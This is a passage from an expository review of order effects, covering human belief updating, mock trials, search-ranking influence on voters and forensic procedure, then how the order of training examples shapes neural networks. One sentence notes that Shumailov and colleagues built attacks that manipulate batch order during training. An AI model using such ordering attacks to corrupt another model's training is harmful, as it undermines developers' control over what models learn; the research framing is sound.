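where b and a are the person's sensitivities to favourable and unfavourable evidence. A step can be larger when there is more room to move, so bad news does more damage to a strong belief than to a weak one, and good news does more for a weak belief. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, an article on financial decisions, describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

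Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 and full sensitivity (a and b are both 1), and receives one favourable and one unfavourable item, each of strength 0.5. If the favourable item comes first, it closes half the distance to 1 and raises the belief to 0.75. The unfavourable item then halves the belief to 0.375. In the reverse order, the belief first halves to 0.25 and then rises by half of the remaining 0.75 to 0.625, so the later item has the larger effect in both orders.

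Working through the same steps with letters gives the size of the effect:

belief with favourable item last − belief with favourable item first = a × b × strength of favourable item × strength of unfavourable item

The result doesn't depend on the starting belief and is never negative, so this rule can produce recency but not primacy. It produces no order effect if all the evidence points the same way. Each favourable item multiplies the distance between the belief and 1 by a fixed fraction, and each unfavourable item multiplies the belief itself by a fixed fraction. Multiplying by the same fractions in a different order gives the same answer.

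All this assumes *step-by-step* answering, in which people revise their judgment after every item. In *end-of-sequence* answering, they give one judgment after seeing all the items. According to the model, if the task is short and simple, they start from the first item and make a single adjustment for all the rest together. This gives the first item extra influence, which fits Asch's result. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* why the prediction changes for complex material such as a trial. Combining many complicated items at the end would require too much memory, so people update as they go instead, and they should then show recency even if they answer only once.

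The last part of the model concerns length. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to new evidence as it accumulates, which favours whatever came early. They counted series of up to about a dozen items as short and those of 17 or more as long. For a mixture of favourable and unfavourable evidence, the predictions are:

| Series | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
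|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

### Judging piece by piece

The model did well in early tests on auditors, who have to revise their view of a company's accounts as documents come in. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, found no order effect in one experiment with only positive evidence or in another with only negative evidence. Two further experiments mixed positive and negative evidence, using either two or four items. Recency appeared in one only when the auditors answered step by step, and in the other with both ways of answering.

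Recency also seems hard to eliminate through training. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993), participants still showed significant recency after being taught to understand the task as fully as possible and to assess each piece of evidence better. The effect was larger when the two conflicting pieces of evidence differed more in value, as the model predicts.

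But when the same people judged several pairs of items, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how much the two items differed in value, whether or not they pointed the same way. Hogarth and Einhorn's rule can't explain this, because it allows no order effect when all the evidence points one way. Grether's rule with base-rate neglect can, because its order effect depends on how much the two signals differ, even if both are favourable.

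Courtroom studies have been less consistent. Qiao and Lagnado's review lists several mock trials that found primacy. In one, participants were more likely to acquit if the defence presented its case early. The review lists more that found recency, for evidence ranging from alibis to DNA and shoe prints. In one of these, more participants voted to convict when the last witness, rather than the first, gave crucial incriminating evidence.

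Qiao and Lagnado suspected that the way participants gave their answers might explain some of the disagreement. They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. It included four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Of 159 participants, 81 gave a probability of guilt after every piece. The other 78 answered only twice, once after each side's complete case. In each group, about half read the prosecution's evidence last.

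Participants who judged guilt after each piece of evidence put its probability at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Order made no significant difference among those who judged each side's case as a whole. The model had predicted recency in both conditions, because a murder case is complex. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who don't have to answer after every piece build a story of what happened, which depends more on how the facts fit together than on which side spoke first.

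A second study analysed 93 participants, who judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a whole. Guilt ratings averaged 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last. That difference could easily be due to chance, though a sample of this size could also miss a real effect of a few points. Still, the 19-point gap in the first study seems to require people to judge the later evidence piece by piece.

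Participants also estimated how likely each finding would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado applied Bayes' rule to these estimates and the participant's previous answer to calculate what the next answer should be. In the piece-by-piece condition, actual beliefs did not differ significantly from the calculated ones at any stage. Bayes' rule produces no order effect by itself, so part of the 19-point gap may have arisen because participants' estimates of a finding's strength depended on what they had already read. Small departures from the rule could also have added up over eight judgments without being detectable at any one of them, because each calculation started from the participant's last answer.

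### Learning what causes what

People who learn about a cause from many individual cases often show primacy, meaning they give more weight to early evidence. Dennis and Ahn's *Primacy in causal strength judgments* reports three experiments in which students saw records of patients who had or hadn't eaten an exotic plant and had or hadn't developed a reaction. In one half of the records, 90% of cases suggested that the plant caused the reaction, and in the other half, 90% suggested that it prevented it. Over the whole set the plant made no difference, so the correct rating was 0 on a scale from −100 (strongly prevents) to 100 (strongly causes).

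In the first experiment, 17 students each saw both orders, with a different plant each time. Their ratings averaged 17 when the evidence that the plant caused the reaction came first and −3 when it came last. The gap was about as large in a second experiment with 62 students, some of whom could earn $5 for accurate ratings. Doubling the series to 80 cases didn't remove the gap. When the researchers spread the two kinds of evidence evenly through those 80 cases, the ratings averaged 2.6, close to the correct answer. The students could evidently learn that there was no relation, but they were misled when the early evidence was lopsided.

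The direction of the effect is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of associative learning. In this model, each case changes an association's strength in proportion to how surprising the outcome is. This is the same kind of step as in the one-parameter training example, where the second example moved the parameter further than the first. Dennis and Ahn simulated the model under 18 settings and got recency in 16 of them with their 40-case sequence and in all 18 with the 80-case sequence.

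Other researchers have found recency in causal learning, for instance with 160 cases and several possible causes at once. So the length of a series can't determine whether primacy or recency occurs, at least not in the way Hogarth and Einhorn proposed.

The time over which people receive evidence may matter more than the number of cases they see. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, 186 people used their phones to follow a fictitious medicine that made a side effect worse in either the first or the second half of 24 episodes and had no influence in the other half. Each person did this once in a single sitting and once at one episode a day. In the single sitting, none of five measures of their beliefs showed an order effect. Over 24 days, four of the five showed recency, with differences between the two orders of roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. Direct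 comparisons of the two timescales were not statistically significant, so the shift towards recency is plausible but not established.

### Is everyone affected?

An average order effect can arise because everyone shifts a little or because a few people shift a lot. The physicians in Bergus and colleagues' study each saw only one order, so either could explain their eight-point gap. Researchers have to give the same person the same evidence in more than one order to find out which.

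In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues tested the effect of order with coloured beads. Participants knew that a hidden box held mostly blue or mostly green beads. They saw eight beads drawn from it one at a time, and after each they estimated the probability that the box was mostly one colour. The sequences came in mirror-image pairs, so that most beads of the majority colour arrived early in one and late in the other. Among 151 participants, final confidence in the correct box was higher when the majority beads came late, and the gap widened as the sequences became more lopsided. A second study, with 91 people in its main sample, replicated the result.

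The researchers fitted Grether's rule to each person's answers. The weight on the prior belief tended to be below 1, and people with lower weights showed more recency. They illustrated the predicted recency with a simulated learner whose prior weight is 0.88 and whose evidence weight is 0.51. In a 60:40 box, five majority beads followed by three minority ones would leave this learner at about 50%, and the reverse order at about 63%. A Bayesian would reach 69% in either order. Participants varied widely, and some had prior weights above 1, which implies primacy.

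Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, found an even sharper division between people. Her participants, recruited online and paid for accuracy, had to work out which of two decks a computer had selected. Deck A held mostly blue cards and deck B mostly orange ones, in a ratio of either 6 to 4 or 8 to 2. In each sequence, participants saw four cards, drawn with replacement, and reported a probability after every card. In the key sequences, three cards favoured one deck and one favoured the other. Each participant saw sequences with the conflicting card in second, third and last place.

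With the 6-to-4 decks, a conflicting card in last place lowered the average final belief by about 10 percentage points. Moving it between second and third place changed the average by only 1 point. The drop came almost entirely from 14 of the 47 participants analyzed, whose beliefs were 38 points lower when the conflicting card came last. Many of their answers fell below 50%, even though three of the four cards pointed the other way. For the remaining 33, order made no significant difference. With the 8-to-2 decks, the beliefs of 11 of 48 participants depended on the order.

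Those proportions, 30% and 23%, may be a little low. Sarnoff recruited 60 people for each version and excluded those who made certain mistakes in at least half of their decisions. One such mistake was answering as though only the latest card counted, which is an extreme form of recency. But even if everyone she excluded was order-dependent, order-dependent people would still be a minority, at 45% and 38%.

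The experiment undermines the claim that order effects are a universal feature of human judgment. Most people barely reacted to order and the rest reacted strongly, so the average response described almost nobody. The same individuals tended to overreact after three cards and again after four, which suggests a stable difference between people. More than a third of people may still be susceptible in other settings. Sarnoff's task was short, its signals were equally reliable, and participants could see a record of every card, so someone unaffected by order there might be affected by it in a murder trial.

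The overreaction was also brief. A conflicting card in third place lowered these participants' beliefs sharply, but one more card for the majority brought them back. Neither Grether's rule nor the belief-adjustment model predicts such a sudden recovery. With a prior weight of 0.8, full weight on the evidence and the 6-to-4 decks, Grether's rule gives final beliefs of 66%, 63% and 60% as the conflicting card moves from second to third to last place. The belief-adjustment model gives nearly the same figures if each card has a strength of 0.2. The final beliefs of Sarnoff's participants barely changed when the card moved from second to third place, but changed a lot when it moved from third to last.

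To test this further, she gave people a single card and a stated starting probability equal to the belief they had reached in the sequence. Anyone who simply combines a current belief with a new signal should answer the same in both tasks, but the order-dependent group did not. After three agreeing cards, a conflicting card left them 19 points lower than the same card did when they started from an equivalent stated probability. They seem to react when a run is broken, and a general neglect of prior beliefs wouldn't produce that difference.

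The majority, who weren't affected by order, also answered differently in the two tasks. Their beliefs were more extreme in the sequence task than in the single-card version, by 13 points after three agreeing cards and a conflicting one. Sarnoff thinks they were looking at all the cards together, which would explain why order made no difference. This is close to what Benjamin and colleagues call pooling, for which earlier studies had found little support.

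### Attention, memory, anchors and distortion

The simplest explanation of primacy is that people get tired or bored and stop attending to later evidence. Dennis and Ahn tested this by offering a $5 reward for accuracy. If inattention caused primacy, the reward should have weakened it, but the groups with and without the reward hardly differed. The test is not decisive, because a reward doesn't guarantee that people read every case. Other studies have found that giving people a second mental task during causal learning moves their judgments towards recency. This also counts against fatigue, because it suggests that primacy takes mental effort. People may need working memory to form an early hypothesis and hold on to it.

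Memory for individual items does not fully explain which evidence people weight most. After the single sitting in the medicine study, participants remembered the first episode better than those in the middle, but their causal judgments showed no primacy. After 24 days, their judgments showed recency, even though they remembered the last episode no better than the middle ones when asked whether they had taken the medicine and felt the side effect. In the bead and card experiments, participants did not need to remember the earlier draws because the screen displayed everything drawn so far.

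People may give more weight to late evidence because they fail to retain their own previous conclusion. Ashinoff and colleagues propose that the mind stores beliefs imprecisely, so someone who had reached 80% can recover only a rough impression of that figure. It is then sensible to give the earlier belief less weight, which results in recency, the tendency for later evidence to count for more. They found some support for this in the variability of people's answers. The explanation fits the gradual recency in their data better than the sudden reactions that Sarnoff recorded.

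*Anchoring* means starting from an initial value and adjusting it for later evidence. The first item dominates if people adjust too little and the last if they adjust too much, so anchoring is a weak explanation of either effect unless something else fixes the size of the adjustment. The belief-adjustment model is more specific. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, the same piece of contrary evidence has more impact the larger the anchor is. The model therefore predicts recency when evidence conflicts and people give a judgment after each item, and experiments have mostly found recency under those conditions. Experiments have given less support to its predictions for single judgments at the end and for long series of evidence.

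People may also distort later evidence to fit a view they formed early, as in the Rabin–Schrag model and in Asch's account of his results. Asch offered some direct evidence that context changes what a word conveys. People's synonyms for "strong" included "fearless" and "helpful" when they heard it after "kind, wise, honest, calm", but "ruthless" and "overbearing" when they heard it after "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm". This evidence is inconclusive, because someone who already dislikes a person may choose a nastier word without having understood "strong" any differently.

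In a more telling experiment, Asch split the six adjectives into two sets of three and presented them to 52 people as descriptions of two different individuals. He then told them that both sets described one person. Thirty-two of the 52 said they had trouble forming a single impression, mostly because the two sets seemed to contradict each other. In a comparison group that heard all six adjectives as one description from the start, only nine of 24 reported difficulty, and only two mentioned a contradiction. Listeners who already had a person in mind apparently found it easy to reconcile "critical", "stubborn" and "envious" with "intelligent" and "industrious".

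Distortion of this kind needs evidence that is open to interpretation. "Impulsive" can be a compliment or a criticism, but the color of a card is unambiguous. This may partly explain why primacy occurs with character traits, while the bead and card experiments produced recency or no order effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because Dennis and Ahn found primacy with unambiguous evidence, such as a patient who ate the plant and fell ill. They suggest that their students either anchored on an early hypothesis or paid more attention to cases that confirmed it, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

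## Can people be steered by sequence, and what protects them?

An order effect becomes a means of manipulation when someone chooses the order to get a particular result. In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007), 118 students imagined that an aunt had given them $150 to buy a handheld electronic organiser. They read six facts about it, one at a time. One was favourable (the organiser did many things), one was unfavourable (it cost $199), and four were roughly neutral. When the favourable fact came first and the price came fifth, 48% decided to buy, compared with 22% when those two facts were swapped.

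The first fact changed how the students judged the rest. They rated the appeal of each fact from 1 to 9, and the four neutral ones averaged 6.1 after a good first fact and 4.9 after a bad one. The students showed primacy even though they gave an opinion after every fact, a condition in which the belief-adjustment model predicts recency.

Giving those ratings might have committed people to their early opinions, so Bond and colleagues repeated one experiment without the ratings. They offered 51 business students a hypothetical lottery ticket with a 2.5% chance of winning $200, and asked how many columns of figures they would add up to get it. The average was 45.5 columns if the students read about the prize first and 26.2 if they read about the odds first.

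A seller can't always rely on putting the good news first. Bond and colleagues mention an earlier study in which trained raters judged a candidate from two work samples that contradicted each other on the same qualities. The later sample had more influence. Bond and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to distort new evidence when it contradicts what they already know on the same point.

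### Timing rewards

A manipulator who doesn't know which order effect to expect can try to learn it from data. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to do this. In their main experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the program determined which squares would earn a reward. It was trained to make people choose one target square as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game.

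The researchers trained a neural network to imitate human players, using the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The program practised on this stand-in, called a surrogate model. They then tested the program on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time on average, even though both squares had the same number of rewards.

In simulated games, the program began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled on the target, the program assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so that those rewards were used up without the player seeing them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only occasionally, saving the remaining rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward,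 so the program put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

The program controlled only the timing of the rewards, but in effect this selected which evidence players saw. Players saw only the outcome of the square they chose, so good timing could hide most of the other square's rewards. Preferring the target was a reasonable response to what they had seen. The experiment doesn't show whether timing would also have steered people who could see both outcomes in every round.

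The program's success depended on a good model of the learner it was steering. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second version against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. That version led Q-learning to the target 73% of the time, but its success rate was only 58% against the network that imitated people. The version trained for people succeeded only 55% of the time against Q-learning.

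Another of their experiments more clearly isolates the effect of order. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The program could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no data on how each person was doing. The 139 people who faced its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It placed more of the rare shapes late, when people were more prone to error, but still spread them out, probably because a dense cluster would have kept people alert. This shows that sequence can cause lapses of attention, which is different from changing what people believe.

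### Ranking search results

The best-known experiments on steering opinion through order concern search engines. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published the first in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate. Participants used a mock search engine to read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, who were unfamiliar to most of them. Everyone had access to the same 30 real results, spread over five pages. For one group, the results favouring Julia Gillard came first and those favouring Tony Abbott last, while a second group saw the reverse and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither.

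In the largest of these experiments, with 2,100 Americans recruited online, the number of people who said they would vote for the candidate at the top of their rankings rose by 37.1%. This is a relative increase, not the share of people who changed their minds. Of the 1,400 participants who saw a biased ranking, 701 supported the favoured candidate before searching and 961 afterwards, a rise from 50% to 69%. The difference between the two ranking groups was still large, with 70% of those shown the pro-Gillard ranking choosing Gillard after the search, compared with 33% of those shown the pro-Abbott ranking.

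The effect was much smaller in a real campaign. During India's 2014 general election, Epstein and Robertson tested 2,150 undecided voters, most of whom knew the three leading candidates well. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6%. With three candidates and random assignment, about a third of participants would have supported the favoured one beforehand, so this amounts to roughly 3.5 percentage points. They also report that the figure rises to 19.8% without the 2.6% of participants who reacted against the ranking, but excluding people because they moved the wrong way would raise the figure even if the ranking had no effect.

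Later experiments by Epstein's group gave similar results. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, used the 2015 British election and found an increase of 39.0%. A standard ranking condition in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* produced an increase of 44.1%. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used data from 2016 to study opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively, or between 9 and 15 percentage points. All the participants had said that they held no strong views on the topic, and nobody measured whether the changes lasted.

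### How much of this is due to order?

Ranking also changes which results people read, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of order. The Americans in the 2015 study spent about five minutes on average with 30 results available, and participants gave most of their attention to the first page. Someone given the pro-Gillard ranking might never have opened a page that favoured Abbott, in which case the ranking selected their evidence as well as ordering it.

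Ranking has the same influence on what people read outside the laboratory. *It's the Algorithm* analysed nearly half a million observations of people using a real search engine and found that ranking misinformation lower reduced engagement with it.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two explanations. They recruited 364 people with mild views on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist, and showed each of them a single page of ten results, five on each side. The most biased ranking put all five results from one side first, while the least biased one mixed the two sides. Attitudes changed by about one point on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between rankings. The data were about 8.6 times as probable if the ranking had no influence as if it had some. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved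 towards the view that most of the results they examined supported.

This is evidence against a pure order effect, but the main test compared the size of the attitude change and ignored its direction. Suppose a mixed ranking moves half its readers one point up and the other half one point down, while a one-sided ranking moves everyone one point up. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, so the test would miss the effect.

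Epstein and Li write that other studies have partially or fully replicated the search-ranking effect many times. Their list includes the study by Draws and colleagues, though that study's main result is hard to reconcile with even a partial replication. There is good evidence that ranking can shift uncommitted people's opinions, at least in a single session on a mock search engine. It is unknown how much of the shift would remain if everyone read everything.

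### Waiting until all the evidence is in

Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial gives some support to delaying judgment, since order mattered only when participants rated guilt after each piece of evidence. But other mock trials have found that later evidence had more influence even when people gave only one judgment at the end.

Avoiding order effects doesn't guarantee sound judgment either. In the same study, participants who judged whole cases and read the defence's case last put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, while Bayes' rule applied to their own estimates of the evidence gave 63%.

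A rule against announcing an opinion early also can't stop people from forming one. Courts advise jurors not to decide until they have heard all the evidence, but Bond and colleagues cite research in which jurors settled on an early version of events and tended to reach verdicts that agreed with it. Bond and colleagues also report that telling people to reserve judgment didn't eliminate their distortion of later evidence in experiments on choosing between options.

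### Alternating and counterbalancing

If the evidence falls into two sides, alternating between them prevents a long one-sided run at the start. Dennis and Ahn's students came close to the correct answer about the exotic plant when the two kinds of cases were evenly mixed. In the British election experiments, Epstein and colleagues found that only alternating the results completely prevented the shift in votes. This is partly expected, because an alternating list favours no candidate. Even so, votes shifted less under alternation than under a biased ranking with detailed warnings.

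Alternation makes results less useful when people rely on their order, as they do when they expect a search engine to put the best results first. Epstein and Li accept that an equal-time rule would make search results worthless in general, but they suggest a possible exception for information about political candidates.

*Counterbalancing* means giving half the judges one order and half the other. Researchers routinely use it to keep order from distorting an average, but it doesn't protect any individual judge. If a large panel had judged Qiao and Lagnado's case piece by piece, with half reading one side last and half reading the other last, the two averages of 67% and 48% would have combined to about 57%. But each half would still have been swayed by its own order, so counterbalancing wouldn't help a defendant who faces a single judge.

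### The last word in court

Trial rules often determine who speaks last. As Qiao and Lagnado explain, English criminal procedure lets the defendant make final representations before the verdict. In US federal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecution then gives a rebuttal. If speaking last is an advantage, the English rule gives it to the defence and the US rule gives it to the prosecution, but neither rule removes it.

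These rules are established practice, but that doesn't mean they have been tested as protection against order effects. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that it matters who speaks last, but their experiments varied the order of the evidence, not of closing speeches. The effect also depended on piece-by-piece ratings, which courts don't normally ask jurors to give. A right of reply has a justification apart from order effects, because it lets each side answer the other, which adds content to the trial as well as changing its order.

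### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners often compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect. An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may then think she sees its features in a smudged trace. *Linear sequential unmasking* is meant to prevent this by fixing the order in which she receives information. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the examiner studies the trace alone and states its distinctive features before she sees the suspect's print. The procedure limits how far she may revise her first analysis, and she has to document any changes.

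The FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because an official investigation had pointed to circular reasoning in the case.

An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of expert and evidence. It ranks information by its relevance, its objectivity and how likely it is to bias the expert. For example, Otgaar and colleagues say a forensic pathologist should examine the body before anything else. By the same reasoning, *Biased and Biasing* recommends that a detective watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony. The criteria could conflict, for instance if the most relevant item is also the most biasing.

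The procedure uses primacy by making sure that examiners, who are still susceptible to order, get their first impression from the trace and not from the suspect. If the laboratory sets the sequence in advance, the procedure also prevents anyone with an interest in the result from choosing the order.

There is plenty of evidence for the problem the procedure addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced examiners. This shows that examiners need protection, but not how much a fixed sequence protects them. Otgaar and colleagues describe the expanded version as a proposed method, so for now it is better to treat it as a well-reasoned recommendation than as a proven remedy.

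### Do warnings and training help?

Training and experience have mostly failed to protect people from order effects. Participants instructed by Tubbs and colleagues still showed significant recency effects, and Bond and colleagues report that experts choosing between options still distorted later evidence.

Noticing a biased order doesn't seem to protect people either. In the large American experiment of 2015, support for the favoured candidate rose by 45% among the few participants who noticed the bias and by 36% among the rest. In the 2017 replication the figures were 68% and 37%. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take a lopsided ranking as a sign that the favoured candidate is better. But the people who noticed the bias may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to sway.

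Explicit warnings are easier to evaluate, because Epstein and colleagues assigned them at random, with 1,200 participants in each condition:

| Warning | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| Banner naming the favoured candidate | 22.1% |
| Banner, plus a label on each result showing whom it favoured | 13.8% |

The labels probably helped by changing what people read. Participants who saw them clicked on lower-ranked results more often and spent more time on them, especially around the sixteenth result, where the labels switched from one candidate to the other. If the labels worked this way, they partly offset the ranking's influence on what people read, and they might help less when people already read everything.

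Vague warnings seem to have little effect. Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Ludolph and others in which people searched for information about vaccination. A general warning that they might meet misleading information had little or no effect on their knowledge and attitudes unless it came with clear factual information. The search results were in random order, so the study tested resistance to misleading content, not to a manipulated sequence.

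A specific warning, however, requires someone to know which side each item favours, and whoever arranged the order has no reason to disclose this. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a browser extension that would detect biased rankings automatically and warn users without the search company's cooperation.

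## How does the order of examples change a neural network?

In ordinary training, a neural network's parameters change after every batch, so it resembles a person who has to give a new opinion after each piece of evidence. A person reading search results, by contrast, can scroll down the list or wait until the end to judge. The more strongly one batch changes the effect of the next, the more their order matters.

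### Two updates in two orders

Suppose training takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. The step on A moves the parameters, and B's gradient at the new point differs from its gradient at the old one:

gradient of B after the step on A ≈ gradient of B − learning rate × (curvature of B × gradient of A)

*Curvature* here means how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. On a hillside, the gradient is the steepness, and the curvature is how quickly the steepness changes as you walk. For a network with many parameters, the curvature is a table called the *Hessian*. Each entry gives the change in the slope along one parameter when another parameter moves a little. Multiplying B's Hessian by A's gradient gives the change in B's gradient along the direction in which A moves the parameters.

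Both orders share the same main movement, which comes from the sum of the two original gradients. They differ only in the correction, so subtracting one end point from the other leaves the order-dependent term:

end point of A-then-B − end point of B-then-A ≈ learning rate² × (curvature of B × gradient of A − curvature of A × gradient of B)

The earlier case with one parameter x, where the two orders ended at +0.25 and −0.25, fits this formula exactly. Example A has target −1 and gradient x + 1, and example B has target +1 and gradient x − 1. Both losses have a curvature of 1, because moving x by 1 changes each gradient by 1.

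The gradients at the starting point of 0 are 1 and −1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the formula gives a gap of 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5, as before. Reducing the learning rate to 0.1, a fifth of its original value, reduces the gap to 0.02, a twenty-fifth of its original value. If the losses were straight lines, with no curvature, there would be no gap.

Real losses have more complicated shapes, but *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the formula's error shrinks with the cube of the learning rate. Sweeney also tested the formula on language models by training a small part of each model on two kinds of data, in both orders, and checking which order gave the lower loss on a third kind. With one step on each kind of data, the formula correctly predicted the better order in 98.1% of comparisons for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, compared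 with 50% for guessing. With 20 steps on each kind, accuracy fell to 73.1% because training had moved further from the point where Sweeney measured the gradients and curvature.

Over an epoch, every pair of batches contributes a term of this kind. An epoch of 500 batches has 124,750 pairs, so the total can be large even when each term is tiny. Shumailov and colleagues designed their attacks to manipulate this total.

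### Why random order cancels much of the effect

Suppose the one-parameter model trains on 100 examples with target −1 and 100 with target +1, at a learning rate of 0.01. Swapping two neighbouring examples changes the final value of x by at most 0.0002. But if all the −1 examples come first, x ends at +0.40, and if they come last, it ends at −0.40. If the two kinds alternate, x ends within 0.005 of zero. A random order typically leaves x about 0.03 from zero.

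Random order works well here because the small contributions point in both directions and mostly cancel. Ten thousand contributions of one unit each add up to 10,000 if they all point the same way, but typically to only about 100 if their signs are random. The cancellation is never complete in a finite run, so two runs that differ only in how the data were shuffled end at different parameters.

Averaging over both orders of a pair doesn't entirely remove the correction. The remainder pushes the parameters towards values where the gradients of A and B point in more similar directions. Researchers call this *implicit regularisation*, a preference for some solutions that comes from the training procedure and not from the loss. In the one-parameter example, the remainder happens to be zero at the starting point, so +0.25 and −0.25 average to 0.

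*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) shows that, with a fixed order, training favours parameters at which each batch's gradient agrees with the starting gradients of all the batches before it. Beneventano's *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) extends the analysis to training in which each example appears once per epoch, where every order has its own implicit regulariser. The order can therefore influence which of several equally good solutions training reaches, and how quickly.

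### Optimizers with memory

Plain SGD uses each gradient once. Many training programs instead take each step along a running average of recent gradients, called *momentum*. AdamW, a common choice for language models, does this and also adjusts the step size for each parameter.

Momentum makes order matter more. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that over a short stretch of training with momentum, halving the learning rate halves the gap between models trained on the same examples in different orders. Under plain SGD, it would quarter the gap. At the end of a 16-step stretch with AdamW, the first gradient had a weight of 0.815 and the last only 0.100, because most of the last gradient's effect was still to come.

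The order of examples can change which of two training mixtures appears better. Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama language model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. The mixtures differed little in quality, and comparing one shuffle of each favoured the worse mixture between 16.5% and 43.7% of the time, depending on the learning rate. In five types of image network, *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) also traces order sensitivity to optimizer memory and finds that resetting the optimizer's stored averages between two phases of training neutralises it.

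### Forgetting, the counterpart of recency

At a learning rate of 0.5, each update of the one-parameter model sets x to half its old value plus half the latest target. This rule has the same form as Grether's rule with base-rate neglect, and it produces recency for the same reason. Ten updates later, an example has about a thousandth of its original influence.

Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025), in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, analyse the effect of batch order near a minimum of the loss. With a constant learning rate, ordinary SGD generally doesn't converge, because the newest batches keep moving the parameters. A procedure that starts again whenever a batch arrives, and applies all the batches so far in reverse so the oldest comes last, does converge to a single point, which depends mostly on the earliest batches. This procedure takes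 too much computation for routine use, but it shows that the same updates can produce recency or primacy depending on the order in which they are applied.

The learning-rate schedule also affects how much order matters. If the one-parameter model's learning rate is 1 for the first example, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, x is always the average of the targets so far, so their order doesn't change the final result. If the rate falls faster than that, early examples count more.

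Real networks also show this balance. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They replaced about 0.2% of the data with chosen documents and kept everything else in its original order. They then compared the result with the official model to measure each document's effect. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Yet whether a document came early or late made little difference to its effect on the final model. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so early documents had a larger effect at first and then lost more of it.

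Forgetting is more severe when the kind of data changes abruptly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that training on new data alone substantially degrades a model's predictions on old data, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Mixing in some of the original training data, or text the model generated beforehand, greatly reduces the damage. Someone who can only reorder examples can't add this extra data, but they can still mix the old and new data throughout training.

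How much a model forgets also depends on the training that comes later. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten more. When the later training repeated the same statements, the model retained about 8% of the original facts. When it used varied examples, retention rose to about 46%. How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference.

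In some of this forgetting, the information remains in the network but can no longer be retrieved. In the same experiments, a model could stop answering questions about a fact yet still give the original statement a higher probability than it did before learning the fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that recall of old facts collapsed when a language model trained on new ones. Removing a single dominant direction from each weight update restored recall, but removing a random direction of the same size did not.

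Traces of training order can also survive later training on shuffled data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a language model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could distinguish facts in the first set from facts in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more epochs on all six sets shuffled together, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

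### Critical periods, the counterpart of primacy

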